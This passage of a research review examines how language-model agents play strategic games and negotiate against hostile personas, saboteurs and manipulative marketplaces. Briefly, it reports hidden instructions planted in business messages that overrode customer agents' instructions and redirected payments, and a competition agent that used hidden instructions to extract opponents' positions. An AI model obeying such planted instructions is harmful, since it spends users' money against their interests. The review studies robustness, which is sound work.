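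| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 | 0.106 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 | 0.122 |

Two of GPT-5.4's figures are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different values, 0.227 instead of 0.126 against the insulting seller and 0.026 instead of −0.001 against the unyielding one. The appendix's margins of error imply about 256 negotiations for each of these figures, half as many as for most other models, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs. The trained buyer earns a higher reward than GPT-5.4 with either set, but its reward against the insulting seller is about four times GPT-5.4's if the 0.126 figure is right and about twice if the 0.227 figure is.

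Liu and colleagues conclude that their buyer remains effective against hostile sellers. It earned more than the other buyers in every condition, but its reward against the insulting seller was only 65% of what it earned against a neutral one, and its reward against the unyielding seller was only 15%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' weaker performance against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", a tendency to make concessions out of apparent sympathy. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4, which was a weaker bargainer than the trained buyer even without the begging. Its reward fell by only 0.022 when the seller begged, which is less than the margin of error. Kimi's and DeepSeek's rewards fell by 0.052 and 0.041, but partly because they closed fewer deals, and a sympathetic buyer would presumably close more.

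Begging hurt the trained buyer more than it hurt GPT-5.4. The share of the trained buyer's negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 92.0% to 76.6%. Dividing its reward by this share suggests that it got about 91% of the range when it reached a deal, up from 84% against the neutral seller. The paper gives 70%, but that figure seems to include the failed negotiations. The begging seller therefore appears to have given up more in each completed sale, and the trained buyer lost reward because more sales fell through.

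### Telling pressure from a harder bargain

The unyielding persona changes what the seller accepts as well as how it talks, so the drop in reward from 0.766 to 0.117 combines the effect of pressure on the buyer with a reduction in the most any buyer could earn. For example, if the cologne seller refused anything below $50, no buyer could get more than $6 of the $32.76 range, or 18%. A reward of 0.117 would then be nearly two thirds of the maximum.

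A tester could separate these effects by having a program set the seller's prices with a fixed rule and a language model write only the accompanying text. The seller could then beg, insult the buyer or stay polite without changing its prices, so any difference in the buyer's results would come from the words.

The published figures already allow a different comparison, which is to ask what the seller gains from each persona. When the two sides reach a deal, whatever part of the range the buyer doesn't get goes to the seller. The seller's average share is therefore roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's average share, with failed negotiations counting as zero for both. Leaving out the penalties for breaking the budget, and using the appendix figures for GPT-5.4, gives:

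| Seller's behavior | Seller's share against the trained buyer | Seller's share against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Begging | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Insulting | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Unyielding | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Begging did not help the seller against either buyer. This differs from the 2024 finding that feigned desperation helps, although the games and models also differ. A seller that refused to concede did very badly against GPT-5.4, reaching a deal in only 6.6% of negotiations. Against the trained buyer, it reached a deal in 40% and earned almost twice as much as the neutral seller.

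A seller that knew the trained buyer's habits would therefore have a reason to be stubborn, though it would still get only 0.27 of the range, about half of what a neutral seller got from GPT-5.4. The trained buyer is the harder of the two to exploit with these four ways of selling, but it is also the only one against which stubbornness helps the seller. A seller trained against a frozen copy of this buyer might well do better than one given a single paragraph of instructions to be stubborn. Liu and colleagues did not train such a seller.

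### Offers above the budget

An offer above the budget is a mistake however tough the seller is, which makes it a cleaner measure of pressure than the reward. The table shows how often each buyer made one:

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
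| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 10% | 8% | 19% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 10% | 37% | 52% |

By this measure, GPT-5.4 withstood every persona. Its low rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers came from missed deals and small shares, not overspending. Llama 3.3, an older model from 2024, offered more than its budget in over half of its negotiations with the unyielding seller. Each such offer earned −1, which accounts for nearly all of its average reward of −0.523.

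Insults and stubbornness increased overspending in the weaker models, while begging slightly reduced it. This is also evidence against the idea that sympathy is the main weakness. These models may be too inclined to reach an agreement and raise their offers until the seller accepts. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also lists overspending as one way that agents trading for consumers could lose them money.

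Liu and colleagues report that training nearly eliminated the problem in Qwen within the first few steps. A developer could get the same protection more simply by having the harness block any offer above the budget. That would prevent the most expensive mistakes, but a buyer could still pay its full budget for everything.

### A seller from another family

The hostile sellers were all the Qwen model the buyer had trained against, with a paragraph added to the prompt. GPT-5.4 as a seller is a better test of whether the buyer's habits work against a different opponent. The trained buyer earned 0.408 against it, just over half its neutral reward, and GPT-5.4 as a buyer earned 0.182. This is good evidence that the trained buyer had learned more than the weaknesses of one seller. It is unclear how much of the drop came from GPT-5.4 being unfamiliar and how much from it being a better seller.

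The trained buyer also reached a deal in 75.0% of these negotiations, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4. The reward assigns no cost to a missed deal, which is reasonable if the user can buy the product elsewhere, but a missed deal may be expensive for a factory that needs a part by Friday. GPT-5.4 would be the better buyer against this seller only if each missed deal cost more than about 1.4 times the bargaining range.

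Results against particular sellers don't show how much a player could have earned in principle. One way to address this is to use games with a known equilibrium. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, published as an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes tests in auctions, markets and public goods games. It compares the models' results with the equilibrium and with their results against rational and adversarial opponents. The abstract reports that the models conceded too much, gave in to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes, but it gives no model names or numbers.

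The comparison with an equilibrium also needs care, because players in a public goods game, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can all earn more if they depart from the equilibrium together. The results against adversarial opponents are therefore more relevant to robustness.

### Warmth and dominance in a large competition

A persona written by a few researchers covers only a small part of what an opponent might try. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated against every other in three final scenarios: the sale of a chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer. The whole competition included about 120,000 negotiations.

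The sale of the chair was a dispute only over price. The other two scenarios involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. The researchers recorded points, deals and how satisfied each agent's counterpart was afterward.

The language model GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals in all the scenarios, and they earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points and dominant ones earned more. Dominant agents also left less value for the two sides to share in those deals. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

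The comparison of completed deals doesn't show that warmth makes an agent give too much away. Suppose there are two possible deals, an easy one worth 60 points to the agent and a hard one worth 20. A cold agent that closes only the easy deal averages 60 points per deal and 30 per negotiation. A warm agent that closes both averages 40 on either measure. The warm agent gave nothing away, but its average per deal is lower because it also closed the less valuable deal.

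Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. Randomly adding a warm or a dominant paragraph to otherwise identical instructions would separate the effect of tone from these other differences. The researchers did account for the same agent appearing in many negotiations, since 120,000 negotiations among a few hundred agents provide far less evidence than 120,000 independent ones would.

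The agent that claimed the most value used instructions hidden in its messages to get its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, and those opponents rated it among the worst to deal with. The best all-round agent was instead instructed to work out its priorities, its price limits and the other side's likely interests before it started, and to keep this plan private. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors.

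### A saboteur among five parties

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies an opponent that hides its aim, unlike the hostile sellers, who acted openly. In its game, five parties negotiate over a project, such as a new development, and must settle five issues with four options each. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total that it should accept. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, for up to 15 rounds. A deal passes if four of the five parties accept it, counting the proposer.

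One party, the saboteur, secretly wants the talks to fail. It can reject reasonable deals or propose ones that others will dislike, as long as its public explanations fit its cover story. It cannot block a deal alone, but it needs only one other party to vote against the deal. Some of the honest parties are hard bargainers, told to hold out for more than their minimum. In the main setting, which has two hard bargainers, those running on Grok-4.1-Fast rejected 81% of proposals that met their own minimum, so the saboteur rarely had to wait long for a second vote against a deal.

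The same five parties played 20 games in a row, with a new project each time. After every game, the honest parties read the public record and updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. Only these scores carried over to the next game. The researchers tried three ways of producing them: a statistical formula that the model supplied with evidence, a fixed checklist of behavior, and the model's own judgment.

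By the fifth game, honest parties in the main setting gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the method. Ranking the four others at random would do so 25% of the time. Spotting the saboteur did not by itself lead to more deals, however. These are the agreement rates for Grok-4.1-Fast when it used its own judgment to assess the others:

| What the honest parties received | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
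|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Their own scores | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with guidance | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with guidance | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Their own scores, with guidance | 53.5% | 68.5% |

The guidance explained what the scores meant and how to use them in proposals and votes. With both the scores and the guidance, agreement rose by 12 points in the main setting and by 23 points in the easier one. In the easier setting, accurate information about whom to trust accounted for 13 of the 23 points, since the same guidance with random scores produced an agreement rate of 55.5%. The remaining 10-point difference, between random scores and no scores, was within the margin of error.

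To check whether the guidance worked by improving the scores, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok the scores it had formed without guidance and added the guidance only when it made decisions. In the easier setting, this alone raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the method. The original scores had been good enough, but Grok had not made full use of them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with knowledge of the other side's preferences.

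The other model studied in detail, Gemini-2.5-Flash, benefited less. It identified the saboteur at least as well as Grok when both used their own judgment, but none of the versions with trust scores significantly changed its agreement rate in the main setting. In the easier setting, its largest gain was 16 points.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on these two 2025 models because trust had room to make a difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, already reached a deal in 94.5% of games without any trust scores and almost never accepted less than its minimum. But all five parties usually ran on the same model, so DeepSeek faced only a DeepSeek saboteur. Its high agreement rate may mean that it was good at reaching agreement or that it was bad at preventing it. Tests with mixed models showed that the saboteur's skill can matter. In the main setting, Grok's agreement rate was 58.5% with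 a Gemini saboteur and 53.5% with a Grok one, and Grok saboteurs were harder to detect. Testing every model against the same capable saboteur would make the comparison fairer.

### Pressure in a simulated market

In a market, a buyer's agent also has to choose whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to test this. In the restaurant experiments that Microsoft summarizes, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents.

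Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the customers. According to the technology news site DIGIT, their methods included fake awards, invented numbers of satisfied customers, warnings about food poisoning elsewhere, and messages intended to override the agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them. InfoQ (2025) reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash was generally resistant but could be manipulated by strong hidden instructions. It also reports that these instructions redirected every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to the manipulative business. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, both small open models, also paid more to businesses that appealed to authority or popularity.

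Unlike the pleas and insults from Liu and colleagues' sellers, a false award claim would be a good reason to choose a restaurant if it were true. A customer agent therefore can't dismiss it on tone alone and has to check it. If the market offers no way to do that, the agent can at best discount what businesses write about themselves.

Models that resisted manipulation could still choose badly. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit that Claude Sonnet 4 obtained for its customers fell from 1,800 to 600 units. *Magentic Marketplace* also reports that all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A business could exploit this without lying or applying pressure. Holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them in random order would remove the advantage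 of speed, though a model could still favour whichever proposal it saw first.

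## Why players fail: observation, belief and action

Choosing a move against an unknown opponent takes three steps: reading the history of the game, forming a belief about what the opponent will do next, and choosing the action that suits that belief. A fault at any step can lead to the same bad move, so the move alone doesn't show which step failed.

### One bad move, three possible faults

Suppose a model plays the Stag Hunt repeatedly, with the payoffs from the start of this reference. Its opponent is a script that chooses Stag with a fixed probability *q*, which the model doesn't know. In eight rounds the opponent has chosen Stag seven times and the model only once. Stag is the better choice whenever *q* is above one third, so the model should now choose Stag, but it chooses Hare.

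| Faulty step | What goes wrong | Belief about *q* | Stag would earn | Hare would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The model takes its own moves for the opponent's | 1/8 | 1.63 | 2.25 |
| Belief | It counts correctly but expects the opponent to return to Hare | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Action | It expects Stag but miscalculates, or prefers the letter that stands for Hare | 7/8 | 5.38 | 3.75 |

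In the first two rows, Hare is the best response to a mistaken belief, so the choice itself is wrong only in the third. A tester could ask the model to list the opponent's moves, estimate *q*, and then choose an action for a given *q*. But the questions may change how the model plays. In Akata and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 began taking turns only when it had to predict the script's move before choosing its own.

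The steps also form a loop, because a player's actions affect what it can observe. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects. The player can only find out which one it faces by cooperating at least once.

### Reading beliefs from activations

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined models' beliefs without relying on the models' written output. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict a fact from these numbers.

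They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, both from 2025, on three kinds of game:

- In repeated two-action games, the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, and the opponent chose A or B with fixed, hidden probabilities.
- In an enlarged Kuhn Poker, three players each held one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

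The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose. They collected 4,000 records for the two-action games. They trained the probes on 65% of these, used 15% to adjust the settings and kept 20% for testing. They also asked each model directly what it thought the hidden fact was.

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe.

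The models' beliefs were less accurate when they took more steps to work out. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent with different move probabilities, probes on the larger models identified the right type in over 75% of games. When each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% by chance.

The models also updated their beliefs less well as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in the decoded beliefs with the changes required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between them was less than half its initial value. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover from Llama's activations than those in the middle. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well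 at the start and end and badly in between, but they did not test this.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract certain information from the model's activations. The formula might be computing that information itself, so the researchers trained a similar one directly on the payoffs and moves in the prompt. It did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting moves. It did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the model must have processed the prompt to make those predictable from its activations.

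A probe does not show that the model uses this information. It also has an advantage over the model's own answers because it was trained on thousands of games with known solutions, so its predictions can reflect how common each kind of opponent is in the experiment. The model answered without any such examples. This difference may explain part of the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers, and a tester could reduce it by first showing the model some solved games.

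Changing the activations gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses its belief about its opponent. Sobotka and colleagues shifted them in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the models' play towards their usual play against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. The weak effect could mean that the model makes little use of its belief, or that the probe found only part of how the model represents it.

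### How much do unused beliefs cost?

The researchers then compared what the models earned in the two-action games with what they could have earned. Always choosing the best response to the opponent's true strategy would earn more than choosing at random, and Llama achieved 34.4% of that gain. If it had chosen the best response to the belief decoded from its own activations, it would have achieved more than 97%. Sobotka and colleagues call this failure to turn beliefs into good actions the "belief-action gap".

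They also report that responding to the decoded beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. This counts any gain, however small, so it would include a game in which a model already chose the right action with 95% probability and would have gained only slightly from choosing it every time. The 34.4% figure is a better measure of how badly Llama played.

These games require little knowledge of the opponent, so the size of the gap does not show that unused beliefs caused it. With random payoffs, one action is dominant in half of all games, including the one in the researchers' sample prompt. If the opponents' hidden probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the belief experiments, a player who ignored the history and treated the opponent's two moves as equally likely would cover about 87% of the distance from random to optimal play. Llama did far worse,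 so most of its loss probably came from failing to compare the payoffs in the prompt rather than from failing to use what it had learned about the opponent.

Some of the failure comes from a preference for the letter A. Llama often chose the best response with a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but with a much lower probability when it was called B. Llama still preferred A when B came first in the prompt.

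Stating the decoded belief in the prompt weakened this bias and changed the models' play considerably, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. If the only problem were that the belief did not influence the decision, stating it should have helped more.

In a separate test, however, Llama chose the best response in 94% of games when the prompt gave two possible payoff tables for the opponent, even though the probe was worst at identifying the opponent's type in that setting. Llama did worse when the prompt also listed possible strategies. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have misdirected the model, but they did not test this.

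### Negotiators who know what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues studied the same problem in longer conversations. Their buyer and seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. Each side has private weights for these terms. In some conditions, one or both sides also get a ranked summary of the other's preferences.

The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, and a second used DeepSeek-R1. Both are 2025 models that reason before each offer. Each condition had 100 negotiations. On the scale below, 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

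| Who knew the other's preferences | Qwen buyer | Qwen seller | Qwen, no deal | DeepSeek buyer | DeepSeek seller | DeepSeek, no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.07 with either model, about three times the standard error. The seller's own score fell slightly in both experiments, but the drops could be due to chance.

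The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0 for both sides, informing the Qwen seller lowers its average score from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's almost unchanged at about 0.56. The DeepSeek buyer still gains. The informed seller gets no advantage under either scoring method.

The sellers had noticed the information. By the middle of the negotiation, more than about 70% of the preferences that informed agents attributed to the other side were correct and among its five most important. The prompt had listed those preferences, so this is mainly evidence that the agents read the list and kept it in mind. Agents without the list also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence that they could infer preferences from the conversation.

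The difficulty was in using this knowledge. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return. The average price differed by less than $1,000 from deals in which the buyer gave way.

Opening offers also seem to have influenced the deals. In 123 completed sales of one type of car, the final price was closely related to the first proposed price but only weakly related to how much weight either side gave to price. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. But the agents chose their own opening prices, so an agent that opened firmly may also have bargained firmly afterwards. Assigning opening prices at random would separate the two effects.

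The researchers then made both sides write a plan before every offer, naming something to give up and something to demand in return. For informed Qwen agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The distance from the nearest efficient deal, one where neither side could gain without the other losing, stayed about the same (0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it). DeepSeek also showed no clear gain in efficiency.

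In the Qwen negotiations without a plan, by contrast, knowing each other's preferences reduced this distance from 0.084 to 0.053. The information helped the pair find better deals, even though it gave the player who had it no reliable advantage. The plans often failed to build on each other. In one example, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

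The instructions may explain some of the sellers' generosity. In every agent's prompt, the researchers stressed that reaching a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. They also set the walk-away point at the worst permitted contract, so almost any deal was better than walking away. But they also told the informed agents never to give anything away for free.

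### Four explanations and what they predict

Each of the main explanations for such failures can be stated as an argument:

- Recall: Training data contain standard answers to famous games. A prompt that resembles one of these games makes its standard answer more likely. The model may therefore give that answer even when it is wrong for the game in the prompt.
- Agreeableness: Training rewards models for being helpful and pleasant. This habit carries over into games. The model therefore cooperates or concedes even when it would earn more by refusing.
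- Weak calculation: Finding a best response requires weighing payoffs by their probabilities and comparing the results. The model often gets this wrong. It therefore plays badly even when its belief is accurate and it wants only points.
- A broken link: The model's activations contain an accurate belief about the opponent. The process that selects its action makes little use of this belief. The model therefore plays as though it knew less than it does.

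The last two are easy to confuse, and Sobotka and colleagues' term "belief-action gap" covers both. They lead to different predictions, however:

| Explanation | Changed prompt, same payoffs | Changed payoffs | Hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Disguising a famous game changes the model's play | The old answer persists | The model keeps its standard answer even when the opponent exploits it |
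| Agreeableness | Generosity survives neutral wording | The model shares even when sharing becomes expensive | Pleas win concessions that the same offers without pleas would not |
| Weak calculation | A layout that makes payoffs easier to compare helps | Errors increase with the number of actions and occur even when one action is dominant | The model loses when the best reply is hard to work out |
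| A broken link | Stating the opponent's likely move helps | Errors mostly disappear when one action is dominant | The model identifies the opponent's tactic but keeps losing to it |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested how changes to the prompt affected play. Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models, all from 2024, played a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. When asked only for a move, they cooperated in every round. They continued to cooperate when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled its payoffs, but not when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels.

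This is evidence that the models weren't recalling the game by name. A general tendency to share doesn't fit either, because it should have persisted under the neutral labels. The models seem to have responded to the words themselves, although they may have done so because they were trained to be agreeable.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models are capable of equilibrium play but that a circuit triggered by these words suppresses it. Their own results make that capability doubtful. In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels in place of the misleading words, the larger Qwen model came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games, the smaller one in 17% and Llama-3-70B in none.

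The payoffs in Sobotka and colleagues' experiment were random, so recall of familiar games probably doesn't explain the failures there either. Generosity is probably not the main cause. A player who knew the opponent's strategy and valued the opponent's points as much as its own would still cover about 70% of the distance from random play to the best response, twice as much as Llama did.

To check how later training affects the gap between activations and stated beliefs, the researchers repeated the belief tests on smaller Qwen3 models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. They mostly found the same gap. They did not repeat the payoff comparison on these models, so the results provide little evidence about how training affects the choice of action.

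Famous games with changed payoffs would test recall more directly. Near-even play in altered Rock-Paper-Scissors could come from recall or weak calculation, so the change needs to make the familiar answer clearly wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but here it gives the responder 40 points. A responder who follows the payoffs should reject an offer of 37.

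The predictions about hostile opponents have had less direct testing. Begging had only a small effect on GPT-5.4 in Liu and colleagues' negotiations, which is evidence against agreeableness in that model. Sarker and colleagues' honest negotiators often identified the saboteur but made little use of that knowledge until they received guidance, as expected if the link between belief and action is broken. Neither experiment examined activations or distinguished a failure to use a belief from a failure to calculate the best reply.

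### Whether longer reasoning repairs the link

When a model reasons in writing, its beliefs and calculations become part of the text it uses to produce its move. Written reasoning could therefore help both when a model calculates poorly and when it fails to act on its beliefs. Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed effects on the models in Herr and colleagues' 2024 study, but reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 provide a stronger test of whether written reasoning helps.

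Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before answering. In almost every test, their stated beliefs were much more accurate than those of models that did not reason. The preference for a particular letter mostly disappeared. Their belief updates still became less accurate over time, but more slowly.

The researchers did not report whether these two models also earned more, because they compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. This 2026 model would have earned more by best responding to its stated belief in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. The increase suggests that success in the smallest games doesn't carry over reliably to slightly larger ones.

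Reasoning models can also be strong in one game and weak in another. Jia and colleagues found that o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most of their 13 games. On their scale, where 0 means choosing at random, DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.2 in one game that rewards cooperation but 0.08 in a basic competitive game. o1 scored 4.7 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in a game of the Prisoner's Dilemma type. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) tested whether models could predict the payoffs of 121 games. o1's predictions were closer to the game-theoretic values than the other language models' predictions, but still well short of perfect.

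Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* studies a small reasoning model from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in 250 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers measured the model's belief about which opponent it faced and which move it favoured.

The model's belief about its opponent's strategy typically settled 29% of the way through its reasoning when the opponent always defected, but only after 88% when the opponent played tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the rounds that it ended with the wrong belief about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier. It could not always avoid this mistake, because it saw only the last ten rounds and its own defections could make tit-for-tat look the same as constant defection. Against an opponent that chose at random, it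 identified the strategy only 26% of the time but still gave the best action an average probability of 0.87. When unsure, it tended to defect, which is the best reply to random play but a poor one to tit-for-tat.

Even the newest models can choose a poor strategy after reasoning. The six models in Foster's matching-pennies games reasoned before answering and still favoured the action with the larger prize. The models selling cars in Cosentino and colleagues' study also reasoned before every offer, but gained nothing from knowing what the buyer wanted.

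## Designing a test that combines opponents, data and prompts

Most of the experiments described so far changed only one factor, either the wording, the opponent or the training data. A company that lets a language model buy its supplies will face all three kinds of change at once, because its suppliers write and bargain in different ways and the developer may have trained the model on deals unlike the company's own. A test for such a purchasing agent can combine the three, starting with a game in which the tester knows how well a perfect buyer would do.

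### A game with a known best result

Suppose the agent can spend up to $100 on a part and makes the supplier a single offer. The supplier accepts any offer at or above a secret minimum, which is equally likely to be $40, $60 or $80. The agent gains whatever is left of its budget if the supplier accepts, and nothing otherwise.

| Offer | Chance of a deal | Average gain, $100 budget | Average gain, $160 budget |
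|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1/3 | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| $60 | 2/3 | $26.67 | $66.67 |
| $80 | 1 | $20.00 | $80.00 |

With the $100 budget, the best offer is $60, which gains $26.67 on average. An agent that always offers $80 gains $20 on average, so its play costs it $6.67 a game. Comparing the agent with a buyer who knew the minimum each time, and so gained $40 on average, would overstate this loss as $20, because nobody could earn $40 from the information in the prompt.

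A realistic test needs several rounds of offers. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test can still have a known best result. The model negotiates with a program that has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The tester knows the program's rules and how common each type of opponent is, so a computer can work backwards from the last round to find the plan that earns the most on average. The tone of the program's messages never affects its offers, so the tester can separate the effect of pressure from that of hard bargaining, which was not possible with Liu and colleagues' unyielding seller. Thirteen language models and three simple programs that concede at a fixed rate played the same 1,800 episodes.

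The same set-up can help show whether a fault lies in the agent's inference or in its choice of action. The tester runs each episode three times, once giving the agent no help, once giving it the correct probability of each supplier type, and once telling it the supplier's true type. If the correct probabilities raise its gain, it was drawing poor conclusions from the supplier's behavior. If it still plays badly when it knows the true type, it is failing to act on what it knows. *TERMS-Bench* uses a reference plan that is optimal given the probability of each type. An agent that knows the true type could beat that plan, so its play in that run should be compared with a reference plan that also uses the true type.

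Another possible benchmark is an equilibrium, which Liang and Xu (2026) used in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* to assess nine models in 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of cases but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. However, a buyer facing a weak supplier could do better than the equilibrium and still miss much of the available gain, so the best possible result against a known supplier is a better benchmark for a single agent.

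Liang and Xu also counted contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group of models accepted these in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. A purchasing test should count such deals separately, because a good average gain can hide them.

### Writing the prompts and changing the payoffs

Using every combination of two stories, two orders of information and three layouts gives 12 payoff-equivalent prompts. All 12 should state that the goal is to keep as much of the budget as possible. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recommend that each prompt contain enough information to reconstruct the payoffs exactly. A person who has not seen the original can check this by trying to reconstruct them from the prompt.

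That check does not catch differences in emphasis. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) described a bluffing game in three ways. When GPT-4o-mini held a low number, it bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65% and 67% under the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time under all three. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the permitted claims more prominently, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini was sensitive to the description but not which part of it mattered.

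The tester should keep six of the prompts back until the developer has finished adjusting the agent. Using several prompts also matters when a company chooses between agents. *MEMO* (2026) had six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, play Kuhn Poker under five nearly equivalent prompts, and their ranking often reversed from one prompt to another.

The next changes should alter the agent's play. Raising the budget from $100 to $160 moves the best offer from $60 to $80. Some games should have a minimum above the budget, so that the agent has to leave without a deal. Multiplying every amount by ten, by contrast, should only multiply the offers by ten.

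The tester also has to fix how much the agent reasons before it answers. Dong and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting reduced the dependence on wording by about 80% in simple matrix games but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game.

### Choosing suppliers and training data

The test needs five opponents: the supplier that the agent trained against, two programs it has never played, a language model from another developer and a trained adversary. It also needs two sets of training data, one with varied suppliers and one with a deliberate skew, such as suppliers that always give in after a third refusal. To allow for chance, the developer trains four copies of the agent on each set. A company that cannot retrain the model has to leave out the comparison of training data.

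Because a stubborn supplier limits what any buyer can gain, the tester should measure the agent's loss by subtracting its gain from the best possible gain against the same supplier. If the supplier is a neural network, calculating the best possible gain exactly may be impractical. The tester can instead freeze the network and train a rival buyer against it. The best possible gain is at least what the rival earns, so the agent's loss is at least the rival's gain minus the agent's.

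### Crossing the factors

Suppose an agent gets 80% of the best possible gain with neutral wording and a familiar supplier. Changing only the wording, to a friendly tone, lowers this to 78%, and changing only the supplier, to an adversary, lowers it to 74%. If the effects added up, the agent would get 72% with both changes. But it could also get 35%. Friendly wording might, for example, make the agent willing to grant concessions that an adversary asks for and the familiar supplier never does. Only a test that combines both changes would reveal this.

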